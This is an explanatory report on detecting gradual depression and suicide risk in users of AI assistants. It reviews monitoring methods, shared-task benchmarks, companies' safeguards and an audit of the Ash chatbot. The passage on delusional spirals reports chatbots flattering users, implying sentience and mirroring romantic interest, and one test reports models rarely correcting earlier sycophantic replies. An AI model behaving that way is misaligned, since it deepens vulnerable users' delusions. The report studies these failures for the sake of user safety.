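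In simulated data, these charts detected depression up to 16 days earlier than the standard chart, without more false alarms. The benefit was largest when events affected mood strongly and depression affected it weakly. It also depended on knowing which days had bad events. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled 10% to 30% of the days, false alarms came sooner. On real ratings from the man who reduced his antidepressant, the new charts mostly signaled at about the same time as the standard one. They did better for two of 12 feelings, but those warnings were brief.

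The simulation also made detection easier in other ways. It provided 300 days of baseline, had no missing days and made depression begin suddenly. It assumed that an event affected mood only on the day it happened and that depressed people have no more bad events than others. Neither assumption fits a slow decline. A man who is becoming depressed may miss deadlines, argue with his partner and lose his job because of the depression. Discounting his low mood after each event would remove part of the evidence that he was ill.

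### Silence

All these charts change only when a new score is added. If the man in the worked example stops writing in week 7, his running average stays just below the limit for as long as he is away, however ill he becomes. Or he may write now and then, but only on his better days. If he wrote only in weeks when his score was 10 or lower, the average could never cross the limit.

People who are doing badly may be more likely to stop reporting how they feel. Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults*, analyzed two trials of smartphone apps for depression. They defined improvement as a drop of at least five points between a person's first and last PHQ-9. People who did not improve filled in their last questionnaire after a median of 49 days, compared with 70 days for those who did. The average difference was smaller, at 7.4 days.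 People who felt they had improved less also completed fewer questionnaires.

Part of this difference could be an artifact. Depression scores in the trials fell over time, so someone who stopped after a month had less time to improve by five points than someone who stayed for three months. People who stopped early may also have recovered later without anyone recording it. The group that did not improve included people whose depression stayed the same, so the result is not specific to deterioration.

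A smaller study, *Usability, Acceptability, and Adherence to an Electronic Self-Monitoring System*, provides more direct evidence. It followed 45 patients with major depression around the time they left the hospital. Eleven dropped out, six of them because their depression had worsened. But five other patients kept reporting even though they became so ill that they returned to the hospital.

Shorter gaps in answering seem to mean less than stopping altogether. In *Smartphone-Measured Sleep Health Risk Factors Detect Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adolescents*, teenagers answered only about 38% of weekly surveys, and those who had a suicidal crisis missed no more than the rest. Only 11 had such a crisis, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* tracked people in Germany who were starting psychotherapy.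 Over one week, they were no more likely to skip a prompt after reporting suicidal thoughts. A single missed answer is therefore poor evidence of anything, though giving up altogether may be weak evidence that a person is not getting better.

People have no set schedule for writing to an assistant, so a chart of silence would have to compare each gap with the person's usual pattern. It could track the days between conversations and flag when someone who normally writes every two or three days has been quiet for three weeks. Most of its alarms would probably be for people who had lost interest, since the typical user of Ash had largely stopped writing within six months. A long silence is more worrying if the running average was already rising when it began, so the last few conversations before a gap may be more informative than the gap.

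## Detecting turning points in a series of texts

A control chart signals when a score leaves limits calculated from a person's own baseline. Another approach is to have people read someone's posts in order and mark where the mood changed, then train software to find the same places. Much of this work comes from two series of research competitions, CLPsych and eRisk. The organizers give every team the same data and score its predictions against hidden answers.

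### Switches and escalations

CLPsych is the Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology. Its 2022 competition asked teams to find two kinds of change, which Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task*, define as follows:

- A *switch* is a sudden shift in mood from positive to negative, or the reverse.
- An *escalation* is a gradual move from a neutral or negative mood to a very negative one, or from a neutral or positive mood to a very positive one.

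If a reader rates the mood of five posts from 1 (worst) to 10, the ratings 7, 7, 2, 3, 2 contain a switch at the third post, while 5, 4, 4, 3, 1 form an escalation that peaks at the fifth. Both terms also cover improvement, so a system that warns of deterioration would have to identify the direction of each change too.

Four hired annotators read 255 timelines from Reddit, most of them about two months long. About 7% of the posts received the final label "switch" and 16% "escalation". The annotators often disagreed. At least three of the four agreed on only 26% of the posts that any of them marked as a switch, and on 31% of those that any of them marked as an escalation. Some of this disagreement was probably about exactly which post began a change, and one of the competition's scoring methods accepted predictions that were a few posts off.

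The organizers also chose timelines in which people wrote a lot about their mental health. In the largest of the three collections, between 17% and 82% of each person's posts were in mental health forums. Conversations with an assistant rarely focus on mental health to that degree. Annotators might have marked no change in the invented series of six messages about dinners and deadlines, because the writer never states a mood.

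### One entry from 2026

By 2025 the organizers had added a second way of describing posts. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adaptive states, which help a person cope, from maladaptive ones, which do not. Someone who writes "I canceled on everyone again, but I did call my doctor" shows both. The 2026 competition combined this distinction with the search for switches and escalations (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task*, 2026).

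A team from the City University of New York built its entry in stages, as Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026) explain in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*:

1. Open language models receive a post, definitions of the states and examples from other people's posts. They list the feelings, behaviors, thoughts and desires that the post expresses, and sort them into adaptive and maladaptive.
2. The models also rate how strongly each of the two states is present, from 1 to 5. The team runs several models several times and combines their answers by vote.
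3. Software condenses each post into six numbers, three for each state: its rating, the number of elements found, and how much the rating differs from that of a neighboring post.
4. Two conventional classifiers, one for switches and one for escalations, receive these numbers for a window of neighboring posts and decide whether the post in question marks a change.

The first stage makes many errors. In one test, a model listed 555 elements in posts where annotators had found 292. The team's labels were still the best in the competition. Overcounting may do limited harm to the later stages if it is about equally common in every post, because the classifiers compare posts with one another.

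The entry's combined score for detecting changes was an F1 of 0.572. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real changes found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. In *DreamerNLplus*, an entry from Leiden and Lancaster, Zhyrko, Lal and colleagues (2026) prompted a small language model with each post and up to five earlier ones. Its recall for switches was 0.76, but its precision was 0.30, which gives an F1 of 0.43. These rates fit a test set with 21 switches, of which the model found 16 while raising 37 false alarms. The team's other method, a conventional classifier, apparently found 5 of the 21 and raised 6 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.31. The first method has the higher F1, but a company that had to act on every alarm might prefer the second.

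The official ranking averages F1 scores calculated across all posts and within each person's timeline. In the version that Zhyrko and colleagues reproduce, the winning team, USAI, scored 0.600. The City University team came fourth, level with the organizers' best baseline, TempoFormer, a model that accounts for the time between posts.

These differences are too small to show which method is better. The training data came from 30 people and the test data from 10, and if there were only 21 switches, finding one more would raise recall by nearly five percentage points. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026*, found that a model with 8 billion parameters did worse than one with 4 billion, probably because about 500 training examples were too few for the larger one. The scores also don't show how well the strongest current models would do, because both this team and the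 City University team kept the sensitive posts on their own machines and used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Posts from the future

For escalations, the City University classifier also received posts written after the one it was judging. This helps because later posts show whether a bad day was the start of an escalation. A very unhappy post is the peak of an escalation only if the following ones are no worse, which nobody can know when it is written. The annotators also saw the whole timeline, so their labels partly depend on hindsight.

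The team's F1 for escalations rose from 0.585 to 0.714 when it added later posts, but it changed the window and the other inputs at the same time, so the gain from the later posts alone could be much smaller.

A live warning system has no later posts to draw on when a new one arrives. It could wait for them, but if someone writes once a week, two more messages would take two weeks. Hwang and colleagues' detector used only the current post and the one before it, and still scored 0.55. That is encouraging for live use, although comparing only neighboring posts can miss a slow decline. The team considered longer windows but used two posts because models with more context overfitted the small dataset.

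### Penalties for late detection

The eRisk competitions, part of a European evaluation conference called CLEF, make delay part of the score. In the early-detection task, a system receives each user's posts one at a time and decides after each whether to raise an alarm. The usual measure is the early risk detection error, or ERDE. It assigns every user a cost and averages the costs:

- A depressed user whom the system never flags costs 1.
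- A false alarm costs a smaller amount, usually the share of depressed users in the data.
- A user who is not depressed and whom the system leaves alone costs 0.
- A correct alarm after k posts costs 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − o)).

The constant o is the number of posts at which a correct alarm receives a penalty of 0.5. Competitions usually report the error for o = 5 and o = 50.

| Posts read before a correct alarm | Cost with o = 5 | Cost with o = 50 |
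|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With o = 5, an alarm after eight posts is therefore worth hardly more than no alarm at all.

A low error can be misleading when depression is rare. *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues, 2025) reports two systems with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.11, which is what flagging practically everyone would produce. Their errors were 0.12 with o = 5 and 0.10 with o = 50. If 11% of users are depressed, a system that never raises an alarm has an error of 0.11, so flagging everyone and flagging no one score about the same on this measure.

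Latency-weighted F1 shows the problem better. It multiplies F1 by a speed factor that falls as the typical correct alarm comes later. The two systems typically raised correct alarms after two posts, so their speed factor was 1.00, but their F1 was only 0.20, which made their latency-weighted F1 0.20 too.

Both measures count posts rather than days, starting from the first post in the data, so an alarm after three posts could come years after someone became depressed. The task also treats each user as either depressed or not, so it rewards recognizing depression quickly but does not test whether a system can tell that someone is getting worse.

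### Interviews with simulated people

An assistant can ask questions instead of waiting for signs. Since 2025, eRisk has tested this with language models that play people with different levels of depression. The interviewing system must not ask directly about depression. It has to estimate the person's score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, and name up to four main symptoms.

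In *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026*, Gong and Guecha (2026) describe an entry that divides the work between two models. One conducts the conversation, starting from prepared questions about mood, sleep or energy. After each reply, the other rates all 21 symptoms and its confidence in each rating. A program then steers the next question toward symptoms that seem severe or remain uncertain, and ends the interview after at most 18 turns.

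| Result | 2025, second-placed team | 2026, best run | 2026, Gong and Guecha's best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Closeness to the true score | 0.89 | 0.925 | 0.906 |
| Average error in points | 6.9 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Correct severity category | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Main symptoms identified | 27% | 30% | 19% |

The competition ranks runs by closeness, which is 1 minus the average error divided by 63. This measure makes results look better than they are, since an error of ten points still gives 0.84. Even the best run of 2026 placed 9 of the 20 simulated people in the wrong severity category.

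Here too, a penalty applies to long conversations. The team with the best run sent an average of six messages per interview, and the penalty reduced that run's category score from 0.55 to 0.39. Gong and Guecha's team sent an average of 11.5, and its run's score fell from 0.55 to 0.25. An assistant has another reason to keep the interview short, because a user who came for a recipe may not put up with a dozen questions about sleep and energy.

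Gong and Guecha's two configurations gave one simulated person scores of 28 and 20, when the true score was 6, in the minimal range. They also overestimated four others, and the researchers blame evasive answers. Another simulated person denied being self-critical in one session and admitted it in the next. To reduce the effect of such inconsistencies, the team interviewed each simulated person 10 to 20 times and submitted the most typical results, which an assistant could not do with a real user.

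Each interview also measures depression only once, so an assistant would have to repeat it weeks later to detect deterioration.

### A trajectory built from several classifiers

*Explainable Detection of Depression Status Shifts from User Digital Traces*, a May 2026 preprint by Belcastro, Gervino and colleagues, describes a method meant to divide a person's whole history into phases. Separate classifiers label each post for sentiment, emotion and severity of depression, but only severity determines the trajectory. The severity classifier gives probabilities for "no", "moderate" and "severe" depression. A post's score is the average of the values 0, 1 and 2 for these classes, weighted by their probabilities, so a post with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 scores 1.1. The method then averages the scores for each day and smooths the series with a moving average.

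To find change points, the software draws a straight line from the first day to the last and splits the series at the point farthest from the line. It then draws a new line through each part, splits again at the point farthest from its line, and repeats this until there are ten segments. A language model summarizes each segment and combines the summaries into a report for a clinician or researcher.

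The method normally stops only at ten segments, so it will find nine change points in almost anyone, whether their mood merely fluctuates or they become severely ill. It also describes only the past and cannot give a warning, because the moving average uses days on both sides of each date and the splitting needs the complete history.

Daily averages can also hide an alarming post. In one published example, a user writes about their own suicide and its effect on their mother. The classifier rated the post as moderate, and that day's score was 0.26 out of 2, presumably because calmer posts lowered the average.

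Belcastro and colleagues tested the reports but did not test the change points. The reports covered 84% of the main topics in a person's posts, compared with 41% for reports by a language model that received the posts without the trajectory. Four language models also rated the new reports higher, including on how well they explained key transitions. But a report divided into dated phases will naturally seem better at describing change, and nobody checked whether the phases matched real episodes of illness.

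### What the labels record

The same gap affects nearly all of this research. CLPsych's labels are readers' impressions of posts. In 2025 the readers were two master's students in clinical psychology, whose well-being ratings correlated at 0.79 on the 23 posts they both rated. Agreement that high means trained readers can interpret a post the same way, but both could still be wrong about how the writer was doing.

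More expertise does not necessarily solve the problem. In 2022, four clinical psychologists judged people's suicide risk from their posts, and their agreement was only 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. eRisk's early-detection data are somewhat closer to a clinical outcome, because the depressed users are generally people who mentioned a diagnosis in a post. But mentioning a diagnosis does not show when an episode began or got worse. The interview task has questionnaire scores, but only for simulated people.

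A system trained on readers' labels learns to detect the changes a careful reader would notice. If someone hides their decline so well that the annotators mark no change, the system will learn to classify texts like theirs as stable. Only repeated questionnaires or interviews with the writers could reveal the decline.

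## Keeping track within long conversations and between separate ones

Software in the CLPsych and eRisk competitions receives a person's posts as one series in date order. An assistant can use everything both sides have written in the current conversation, but it may start the next one with none of that text. To notice a slow decline, it would have to interpret a worrying remark correctly late in a long conversation and connect it with remarks from weeks before.

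### Detection late in a conversation

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested whether a long preceding conversation makes suicidal ideation harder to detect. They inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal ideation, into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, after 0 to 200 speaker turns. Then 49 language models and eight clinicians judged whether each statement expressed suicidal ideation.

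The clinicians had a mean F1 of 0.86 both at the start of a transcript and after 200 turns. Every family of models did worse as the preceding conversation grew. Larger and newer models scored higher but also declined. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns.

The size of the loss depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length. When the researchers extended the test to 1,500 turns with 12 of the best models, the loss was largest after adversarial text, which is written to make a model abandon its safeguards. Repeating the instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in therapy transcripts and recovered 89% of the loss. After adversarial text, the gain was 0.08, only 38% of the loss. These figures imply total losses of very roughly 0.13 for therapy transcripts and 0.21 for adversarial text.

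Because a reminder restored so much of the models' performance in the therapy transcripts, they seem to have lost track of the task and had probably not become worse at understanding the statements. That would be easy to fix, since a company can repeat an instruction automatically every few dozen messages.

The test is less relevant to slow decline than to sudden disclosures. The statements were planted, so a model could completely ignore the distracting text before them without losing anything. In the six invented messages about dinners and deadlines, the earlier text is the evidence. The models in the study also had only one task, whereas an assistant has to notice the remark while doing other work, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

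Companies' own tests of long conversations mostly measure how the assistant replies. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of scenarios that ran over several turns. Its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 98.6% and 86%. The longer tests had stricter criteria, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so conversation length doesn't explain the whole gap.

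All these models have since been replaced, but newer models are not always better in this respect. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports some regressions in replies to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with these by changing the standing instructions that Claude receives on its website. Outside developers who build on the model write their own instructions, so their users may not have benefited.

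### The assistant's influence on the user

An assistant's replies can change the user's mental state that it would be trying to track, whereas a motion sensor does not change how far its owner walks.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labeled each message for features such as delusional thinking, and its labels matched those of human judges on 78% of a test sample. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5%. For example, a chatbot told one user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes worth billions.

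The two sides also seemed to encourage each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages.

These figures cannot show whether the chatbot was leading the user or the user was leading the chatbot, because a user who is already deluded may both provoke such claims and keep writing for longer. The sample is also highly selected, since many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The study therefore cannot show how often long conversations go this way. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model.

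A simulation can test cause and effect more directly. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed. It held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and another model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores rose as the conversations went on, steeply for simulated mania and psychosis and more gradually for depression.

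Part of that rise comes from the study's design. The simulated user was instructed to provoke a failure, and the conversation stopped once it succeeded, so the worst replies tended to come last. The researchers' follow-up experiment is better evidence. They took the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more, replaced it with a calmer version, and continued both the altered and the original conversations. Replies in the altered version were less concerning for the next five turns, by what appears to be about 0.4 points on average. When the researchers instead rewrote the user's preceding message, the chatbot's reply to it also improved.

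A single reply can therefore influence what follows, though usually not by much. Not every chatbot gets worse over a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to 1 across the full range of simulated users, while GPT-5, the next best, averaged about 3. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models without the consumer apps' additional safeguards, and with simulated users rather than patients.

An assistant may also struggle to judge a conversation that it has helped to shape. Anthropic tested this by having newer models take over partway through real conversations, most of them with older versions of Claude, that users had shared through its feedback button. Anthropic says this makes it harder to change direction, because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Opus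 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. In a separate set of conversations where Claude might have been flattering the user or endorsing false beliefs, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time. Anthropic had not checked that all of those conversations needed correcting, so the true rate may be higher, but it still saw significant room for improvement.

These results favor a monitor that takes no part in the conversation. It should also read both sides, because the user's messages alone could show that a belief was growing stronger but not that the assistant kept endorsing it.

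In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) go further and propose monitoring only the assistant. They argue that a company can observe what its own model writes but not the user's circumstances, on which psychological harm depends. They built detectors for eight kinds of risky reply, including claims to have emotions, suggestions that the assistant is better than human company, and promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence. A simple classifier screens each reply, and a language model checks only those that the classifier flags. On human-labeled replies, this combination had an average precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76.

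In logs from the people Moore and colleagues studied, 14.9% of the assistant's replies were flagged as risky, compared with 1.5% in a large collection of ordinary chats. After one kind of risky reply in these logs, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to be of the same kind.

Behavior can cluster in this way even when one instance doesn't make the next more likely. Suppose a chatbot claims to have emotions in a random 20% of its replies in half of all conversations, and never in the other half. The overall rate is 10%, but the chance of another claim straight after the first is 20%, twice the overall rate, even though the claims don't become more frequent as a conversation goes on. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested which patterns predict harm to users.

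The approach is better for privacy because it does not require a company to infer anyone's mental state. For the same reason, it cannot detect a user's decline when the assistant behaves well. In the invented series, the assistant would have suggested easy dinners and written polite excuses, and none of the eight detectors would have flagged anything.

### Evaluating the whole course of a conversation

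In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that most safety tests miss this gradual harm because they grade a single reply, often the last one. Newer tests tend to use about five turns, but harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Even the 50,000 conversations that Transluce simulated averaged only about 20 messages each.

The article proposes that researchers record when the first worrying sign appears, whether the assistant challenges or confirms it, and whether a safety message has any lasting effect on later replies. A chatbot that fails at turn three and recovers by turn six would then get a different result from one that responds well at first and fails later, even though their average scores could be the same. The article also proposes comparing short tests with real long conversations to check whether the short tests are a good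 guide.

A second argument in the article, which applies to nearly all the evidence on language, is that transcripts alone cannot show how someone is doing. Two people can write much the same thing in very different states, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. People can also deteriorate without any unsafe reply from the chatbot, by losing sleep, using it compulsively or withdrawing from others. Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strong their urge to continue is, and then to follow their sleep and behavior. Clinicians would also collect reports of suspected cases and, with patients' consent, link transcripts to health records.

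The article presents no new data, but linked records would provide an independent date for the start of a real decline, which the competitions lack. These records would be slow and expensive to collect. Researchers would also have to link all of a person's conversations, because one conversation rarely covers a whole trajectory. The 19 people in the study of delusional conversations had about 250 conversations each, and half of those conversations had 14 messages or fewer.

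One of these people asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into new conversations and kept refining it. This let the relationship continue across conversations, but the chatbot received only the parts of their history that the user chose to supply.

### How safety summaries work

OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to carry over facts that a user would not necessarily repeat. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that they can't go on, and on Thursday opens a new conversation with a request that would be harmless from almost anyone else. Without Monday's conversation, ChatGPT has no reason to be careful. According to OpenAI, the system works as follows:

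1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note when a conversation contains something that may matter later in a rare, high-risk situation.
2. The company keeps the note for a limited time, which it does not specify.
3. In later conversations, ChatGPT uses the note only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT can then try to calm the situation, refuse to give details or suggest something safer.

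Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much of the past it should include and how long it should be considered. OpenAI has not published the resulting rules, so outsiders cannot tell how plainly someone must express distress before the system writes a note. The company says the notes are not a general memory and are not used to personalize ChatGPT.

OpenAI tested the update on difficult conversations that simulated high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply. It published only the improvement in that rate. The last column of the table gives the highest possible starting rate, since the final rate cannot exceed 100%.

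| Test | Improvement | Highest possible starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 67% |
| Suicide and self-harm, several conversations | 39% | 72% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86% |
| Harm to others, several conversations | 52% | 66% |

Before the update, ChatGPT failed at least a third of the tests with long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and at least 28% of those with several conversations. These figures assume that OpenAI reported relative improvements, so that a rise from 40% to 60% counts as 50%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the failure rates were even higher. The tests were deliberately hard, so ChatGPT probably failed much less often in ordinary use.

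A 39% improvement could have raised ChatGPT's rate from 70% to 97%, or from 20% to 28%. The update was probably worthwhile either way, but only the first result would justify relying on ChatGPT.

OpenAI also had the notes rated in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note could affect replies in several later conversations. The average also does not show whether many notes had small errors or a few had serious ones. The ratings cover only existing notes, and OpenAI published no figures for conversations that should have produced a note but did not, or for notes about people who were in no danger. In everyday chats, it found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

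### Why they would miss a slow depression

The notes and a control chart handle weak evidence in opposite ways, so extending the notes to cover depression as well as acute dangers would not be enough.

The chart adds up small deviations, whereas the safety system judges each conversation separately and keeps notes only on what seems serious enough. If none of the six invented messages seems serious enough, the system writes no notes and has no more history when it evaluates the sixth message than it had for the first. Any notes it does write are also temporary, so they cannot provide an old baseline.

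A record meant to help detect slow decline would have to include ordinary facts, such as the time of a message or a canceled dinner, and cover people while they are still well. It would therefore be far more intrusive than notes about a crisis.

To keep such a record, a company could have a separate model score each conversation on its own, store only the date and the score, and apply a control chart to the series. The results of Kalinich and colleagues suggest that loading months of old messages into one long context could make detection worse, and in the tests with simulated clients, models that received earlier sessions underestimated how much a client had changed. Scoring each conversation separately would avoid both problems, but the individual scores would still contain errors.

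OpenAI has continued to develop its safeguards since May 2026, but in other directions. Its *Our commitment to community safety* applies the idea of patterns across conversations to the risk of violence. The company has also introduced ways to alert other people, including Trusted Contact, a feature for adults in crisis. Chatterjee (2026) had trouble finding the feature, as described in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*.

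In August 2026, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is supposed to notify parents of dangerous chats. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Because the accounts were new, the test does not show how the system handles a pattern that builds up over months. But the system failed to alert parents even to explicit statements, and gradual signs are much harder to detect.

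### Claude and Ash

Anthropic's published safeguards for Claude concern the conversation in progress. Anthropic says that a classifier, a small model, scans "active conversations" for signs that a user may need support. If it finds any, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained counselor. In its protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic mentions no record that would inform the next conversation, though it may keep one. It has separate procedures for cases it learns of in other ways, such as through a report from another user.

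Counting how often someone has triggered the banner would be a poor substitute for such a record, because the classifier is designed to react to fiction about suicide and to people who want to help somebody else, as well as to users in distress. A novelist writing about suicide could trigger it every day for a month.

Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, also has a classifier separate from the model users talk to. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in two steps. A fast model flags anything potentially relevant, and a slower one confirms or rejects the flag. When the classifier confirms a risk of suicide, Ash displays a banner and its replies are monitored more closely for up to five turns.

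| System | What triggers it | Immediate effect | What later conversations receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's safety summaries | Facts that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation | A short note | The note, for a limited time |
| Claude's classifier | Possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction | A banner with crisis resources | Nothing that Anthropic's protocol mentions |
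| Ash's classifier | Confirmed risk of suicide or self-harm | A banner and closer monitoring | No closer monitoring, which ends with the session at the latest |

All three react to acute danger. A mental health product such as Ash has the strongest reason to follow its users from week to week, but its closer monitoring lasts for minutes.

### The audit of 20,000 Ash sessions

Stamatis and colleagues checked how these safeguards performed with real users. They drew 20,000 sessions at random, half from September and half from December 2025, from people who had agreed to share their data for research. They used a language model to screen each session four times for suicidal ideation or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the sessions where the model found signs that the classifier had missed.

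| | September | December | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged by the language model | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, and Ash gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

September and December are not directly comparable because the threshold for a review rose from one flag in four readings to three. The lower threshold had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle.

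The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, or about 15% of the total if all 456 sessions it flagged were real cases. The model that users were talking to gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed sessions, which is good evidence for having more than one layer of detection.

It is weaker evidence about how many cases both layers miss, because clinicians reviewed only sessions that the language model had flagged. To check for others, the researchers gave clinicians 600 random sessions without telling them what the software had found. Six contained suicidal ideation or self-harm, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. The researchers calculate from this that Ash fails in at most 0.5% of all sessions. But only 1% of the sessions contained a case, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean missing half of the cases. Six successes out of six is encouraging, but six cases are too few to rule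 out a high failure rate among such cases.

Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't. The audit also sampled separate sessions rather than whole histories, so it could not measure whether Ash detects that a person is getting worse.

The three failures still show why neighboring sessions matter. All three involved self-harm rather than suicidal thoughts. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user without offering resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and did again three days later. Stamatis and colleagues count all three as failures, which is right for an audit of single sessions. Someone judging Ash's support over several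 weeks might be less critical of the last two.

Earlier context mattered even more for a user who had invented a private code. Shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colors for how close the user felt to acting on them. The user explained the code to Ash and later wrote in symbols and colors alone. The classifier did not react because those messages did not explicitly mention suicide or self-harm. The conversational model recognized the code and gave crisis resources.

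No general list of warning signs could have included that code, and even a detector well trained on the usual language of distress would have missed it if it scored each message separately. The model succeeded because it had the user's explanation. If a user explained such a code in one conversation and used it in another, an assistant would understand it only if its record of the first conversation included what the code meant. A note that read "user discussed self-harm" would be accurate and relevant, but it wouldn't be enough to interpret the later messages.

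## How often an alarm would be right

A monitor such as Ash's can miss people in danger, but it can also raise alarms about people who are well. How often an alarm is right depends on the monitor's accuracy and on what share of the people it checks have the problem. If very few do, most alarms will be false, even with a good monitor.

### Precision when the problem is rare

Suppose a million people use an assistant and 1% of them, or 10,000, are deteriorating. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% flags 8,000 of these. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the other 990,000, which is 49,500 people. Only 8,000 of the 57,500 alarms are right, so the positive predictive value, or precision, is 14%. The general formula, in which prevalence means the share of people who have the problem, is:

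precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

| Share of users deteriorating | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |

The number of correct alarms falls tenfold from each row to the next, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because most users are well in every row.

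The likelihood ratio gives the same results more quickly. It is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 80/5 = 16, and an alarm multiplies the odds that someone is deteriorating by this number. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 16:99, which is again a probability of 14%. Perfect sensitivity would raise the ratio only to 20 and precision to 17%. A specificity of 99% would raise the ratio to 80 and precision to 45%, so reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching the remaining cases.

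Nobody knows which row applies to a general assistant. Of the 217 Ash users who had PHQ-9 scores at week six, 2.3% had deteriorated, and at that rate 27% of this detector's alarms would be right. About a fifth of the patients who wrote to human therapists deteriorated over 12 weeks, and at that rate 80% of the alarms would be right.

### Three real detectors

The classifier that Sehgal and colleagues trained on ChatGPT histories was right for 34% of the people it flagged, in a sample where 25% had at least moderate symptoms of depression. Being flagged multiplied the odds that someone had such symptoms by only 1.5 (the likelihood ratio). Where 5% of people had such symptoms, the classifier would flag a third of all users, and about 7% of those flagged would have them, compared with 5% if people were flagged at random.

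The model that estimated PHQ-9 scores from Ash conversations had a precision of 91%, but 80% of the people in its test scored at or above the cutoff of 10. If only 5% had, its likelihood ratio of 2.6 would give a precision of about 12%. This estimate assumes that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, which is uncertain. Ash users below the cutoff often had mild symptoms, and the model might correctly classify people with no symptoms more often.

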